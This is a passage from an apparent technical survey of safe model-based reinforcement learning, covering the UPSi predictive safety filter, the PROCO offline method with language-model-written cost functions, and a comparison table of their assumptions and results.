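In *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026) argue that X-MPSC doesn't stop the planner from exploiting states where the networks have high epistemic uncertainty. Their filter, UPSi, requires the whole plan to stay in a region where the networks' predictions agree.

To define this region, they separate noise in the system from disagreement between the networks. Each network predicts a mean and a noise variance. Let $\bar\Sigma$ be the ensemble's combined estimate of the noise variance and $\hat\Sigma$ the variance of the networks' means. With one state variable, the measure of certainty is

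$$G = \frac{\bar\Sigma}{\bar\Sigma + \hat\Sigma}.$$

For several variables, the filter uses the matrix version of this ratio and averages its diagonal entries. It accepts a state and action if this average is at least $\xi$. If the noise variance is 0.04 and the disagreement variance is 0.01, $G$ is 0.8. This is enough for the cart-pole, where $\xi$ was 0.7, but not for the pendulum or the drone, where it was 0.9.

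$G$ measures disagreement only relative to noise. If all the networks overestimate the noise variance as 0.4, the same disagreement gives $G \approx 0.98$. But the overestimate also widens the predicted tube, so the plan may still fail because the tube no longer fits within the limits.

UPSi predicts a single tube around the ensemble's combined prediction. For one state variable and no feedback controller, the published formula for the tube's half-width $w$ simplifies to

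$$w_{n+1} = |F|\,w_n + \sqrt{\epsilon}\,\bar\sigma + \tfrac12\,\ell_{\nabla\mu}\,w_n^2 + \ell_L\sqrt{\epsilon}\,w_n.$$

The factor $F$ describes how a small deviation grows in one step, and $\sqrt{\epsilon}\,\bar\sigma$ is the largest noise, where $\bar\sigma$ is the square root of $\bar\Sigma$. The last two terms account for the error from treating the dynamics as linear and the noise level as constant within the tube. The constant $\ell_{\nabla\mu}$ bounds how quickly the slope of the dynamics can change, and $\ell_L$ bounds how quickly the noise level can change.

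Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that this tube contains every state the real system can reach. The proof assumes that the designer knows $\epsilon$ and the two constants. It also assumes that wherever the networks agree closely enough, their combined prediction has no bias and they never underestimate the noise. Coverage therefore no longer has to hold for every state and action, but it now depends on agreement reliably indicating accuracy. $G$ can't detect an error that the networks share, as in the crash-simulation study described earlier.

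To test the theorem, Frauenknecht and colleagues used a cart-pole with known constants and trained the networks on plenty of data. They simulated the system 100,000 times from one starting state, and the tube consistently contained the simulated states. This supports the calculation of the tube, but it doesn't test whether agreement implies accuracy, because they assumed the model was inside the region where its predictions are reliable.

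### What the simplified filter did

Frauenknecht and colleagues used a simplified version of the tube in their learning experiments. They left out the two correction terms and added up the noise as if it were independent from step to step, so that errors partly cancel. They also used no feedback controller and checked only the centre of the tube for agreement between the networks. They acknowledge that these simplifications break the formal guarantee.

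Suppose $F = 1.1$, the largest noise is 0.02, $\ell_{\nabla\mu} = 1$ and $\ell_L = 0$. After ten steps, the full tube has a half-width of about 0.52, while the simplified one has a half-width of about 0.10.

The designer also has to choose how much of the model's predicted distribution the simplified tube should contain. The shares were 95% for the cart-pole, 70% for the pendulum and 40% for the drone. The drone's 40% is the share for all twelve state variables at once, so it understates how well the tube covers the two tilt angles that have limits. For each of these angles, the tube extends 3.2 standard deviations to either side. The pendulum has the narrowest margin, about 1.6 standard deviations.

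In eight runs per task, UPSi had fewer violations than X-MPSC and earned about as much reward as MBPO without a filter. The improvement was larger on the cart-pole and the drone than on the pendulum. The published violation totals appear only as curves, but Frauenknecht and colleagues list how often each filter failed to find a plan during training and how often it changed the agent's action in evaluation:

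| Task | No plan found, UPSi | No plan found, X-MPSC | Actions changed, UPSi | Actions changed, X-MPSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.04% | 0.56% | 11–52% | 0–50% |
| Cart-pole | 0.75% | 7.15% | 46–96% | 0–80% |
| Drone | 0.42% | 0.65% | 81–100% | 0–39% |

The ranges show the lowest and highest values across runs. UPSi intervened more often and still found a plan more often, which may explain why it was safer. Many of its changes may have been small, since the filter picks the permitted action closest to the agent's choice.

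When a search fails, UPSi follows its previous plan, so the failure is not itself a violation. If that plan runs out, the program applies the agent's own action unfiltered. The terminal safe set is only an estimate, as in X-MPSC. Speed also remains a problem. Decisions took at most 0.1 seconds on average on the pendulum, but averaged between 10 and 26 seconds on the drone, depending on the run.

### Learning from data without violations

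*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* also takes a worst case over an ensemble, but in offline learning, where the agent gets a fixed set of recorded data and can't experiment. Such data often contain few or no violations, because a careful operator stops the robot before it hits anything. The last recorded state may be irrecoverable, meaning that the robot would have crashed without the operator's help, but a learning algorithm that relies only on the recorded data treats it as safe.

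The 2026 method, called PROCO, uses a learned model to simulate what would have happened next. It trains an ensemble on the recorded data, simulates trajectories from recorded states and keeps those that end up in a violation. It then learns values from the equation

$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\Big\{h(s),\ \max_{s'\in\hat T(s,a)} \min_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big\}.$$

This is the discounted reachability equation from the section on penalties, with the sign reversed so that a positive value means danger. The inner maximum picks the most dangerous predicted next state. PROCO takes this maximum over the ensemble's predictions for simulated transitions. For recorded transitions, it uses the recorded next state, which is the true one in a deterministic system.

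In PROCO, a large language model, rather than the designer, writes the function that recognises violations, based on a description of the safety rule in ordinary words. The model is instructed to make the function stricter than the rule. If a few recorded violations are available (at most 100), the function must recognise all of them, and it may flag only a limited share of the safe data. When a function fails these checks, the language model gets feedback and tries again.

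A stricter function also counts states close to a violation as violations, so failure comes sooner after an irrecoverable state. Massiani and colleagues recommended an earlier failure signal to keep the penalty small. In PROCO, earlier failure also shortens the simulations, so model errors have less time to accumulate.

The paper's first theorem makes the same two assumptions as Thomas and colleagues, rapid failure and coverage. It shows that every action from an irrecoverable state then has a positive value if $\gamma$ is large enough. But the paper acknowledges that coverage rarely holds in practice. A second theorem instead assumes that the predicted distributions of the ensemble's networks differ from the true one by at most $\delta$ at each step. If a violation is certain after $t$ steps, the value is at least

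$$(1-\gamma^t)\,h_{\min} + \gamma^t h_{\max} - \gamma^t\, t K\delta.$$

Here $h_{\min}$ is the value of $h$ in a safe state, $h_{\max}$ its value in a violation, and $K$ limits how much the expected value of $h$ can change when the distribution changes. With $h_{\min} = -1$, $h_{\max} = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is positive if $K\delta$ is below 0.089 for $t = 10$, or below 0.19 for $t = 5$, so halving the time to failure roughly doubles the model error the method can tolerate.

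The experiments combined PROCO with several existing offline algorithms on simulated tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard benchmark. The paper reports consistently fewer violations than with the original algorithms, and an improvement in safety of more than 400% on data without any violations. Because this figure is relative, we can't tell from it how many violations remained. PROCO uses learned values, approximated by neural networks, to guide the training of a policy, and doesn't certify individual actions.

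### Comparison

In the following table, the worst-case column describes the programs that the researchers ran. The proofs column describes idealised versions of those programs, with exact calculations and all assumptions met.

| Method | Source of the sets | Assumption about the model | Worst case computed? | Proven result | Violations observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMBPO, Thomas and colleagues | Ensemble predictions | Sets contain the true next state everywhere | No, average over networks | Certified actions are safe if the program uses the minimum | Fewer than model-free methods, not zero |
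| CRABS, Luo and Ma | Mean predictions of five networks | Sets contain the true next state everywhere | Yes, but only for states that the search finds | System never leaves the certified region | None in 16 runs, with two to four state variables |
| X-MPSC, Gronauer and colleagues | One tube per network | Real state is always inside or between the tubes | Yes, separately for each network | System can always follow a safe plan | Fewer than other methods; none on the pendulum with a rough physical model |
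| UPSi, Frauenknecht and colleagues | One tube around the combined prediction | No bias or underestimated noise where networks agree; known constants | No, simplified tube | Full tube contains every reachable state | Fewer than X-MPSC on three tasks |
| PROCO, *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* | Ensemble predictions | Coverage, or a small error in the networks' predictions | Yes, for simulated transitions, with approximate values | Irrecoverable states get positive values, which mark danger | Fewer than the original offline algorithms |
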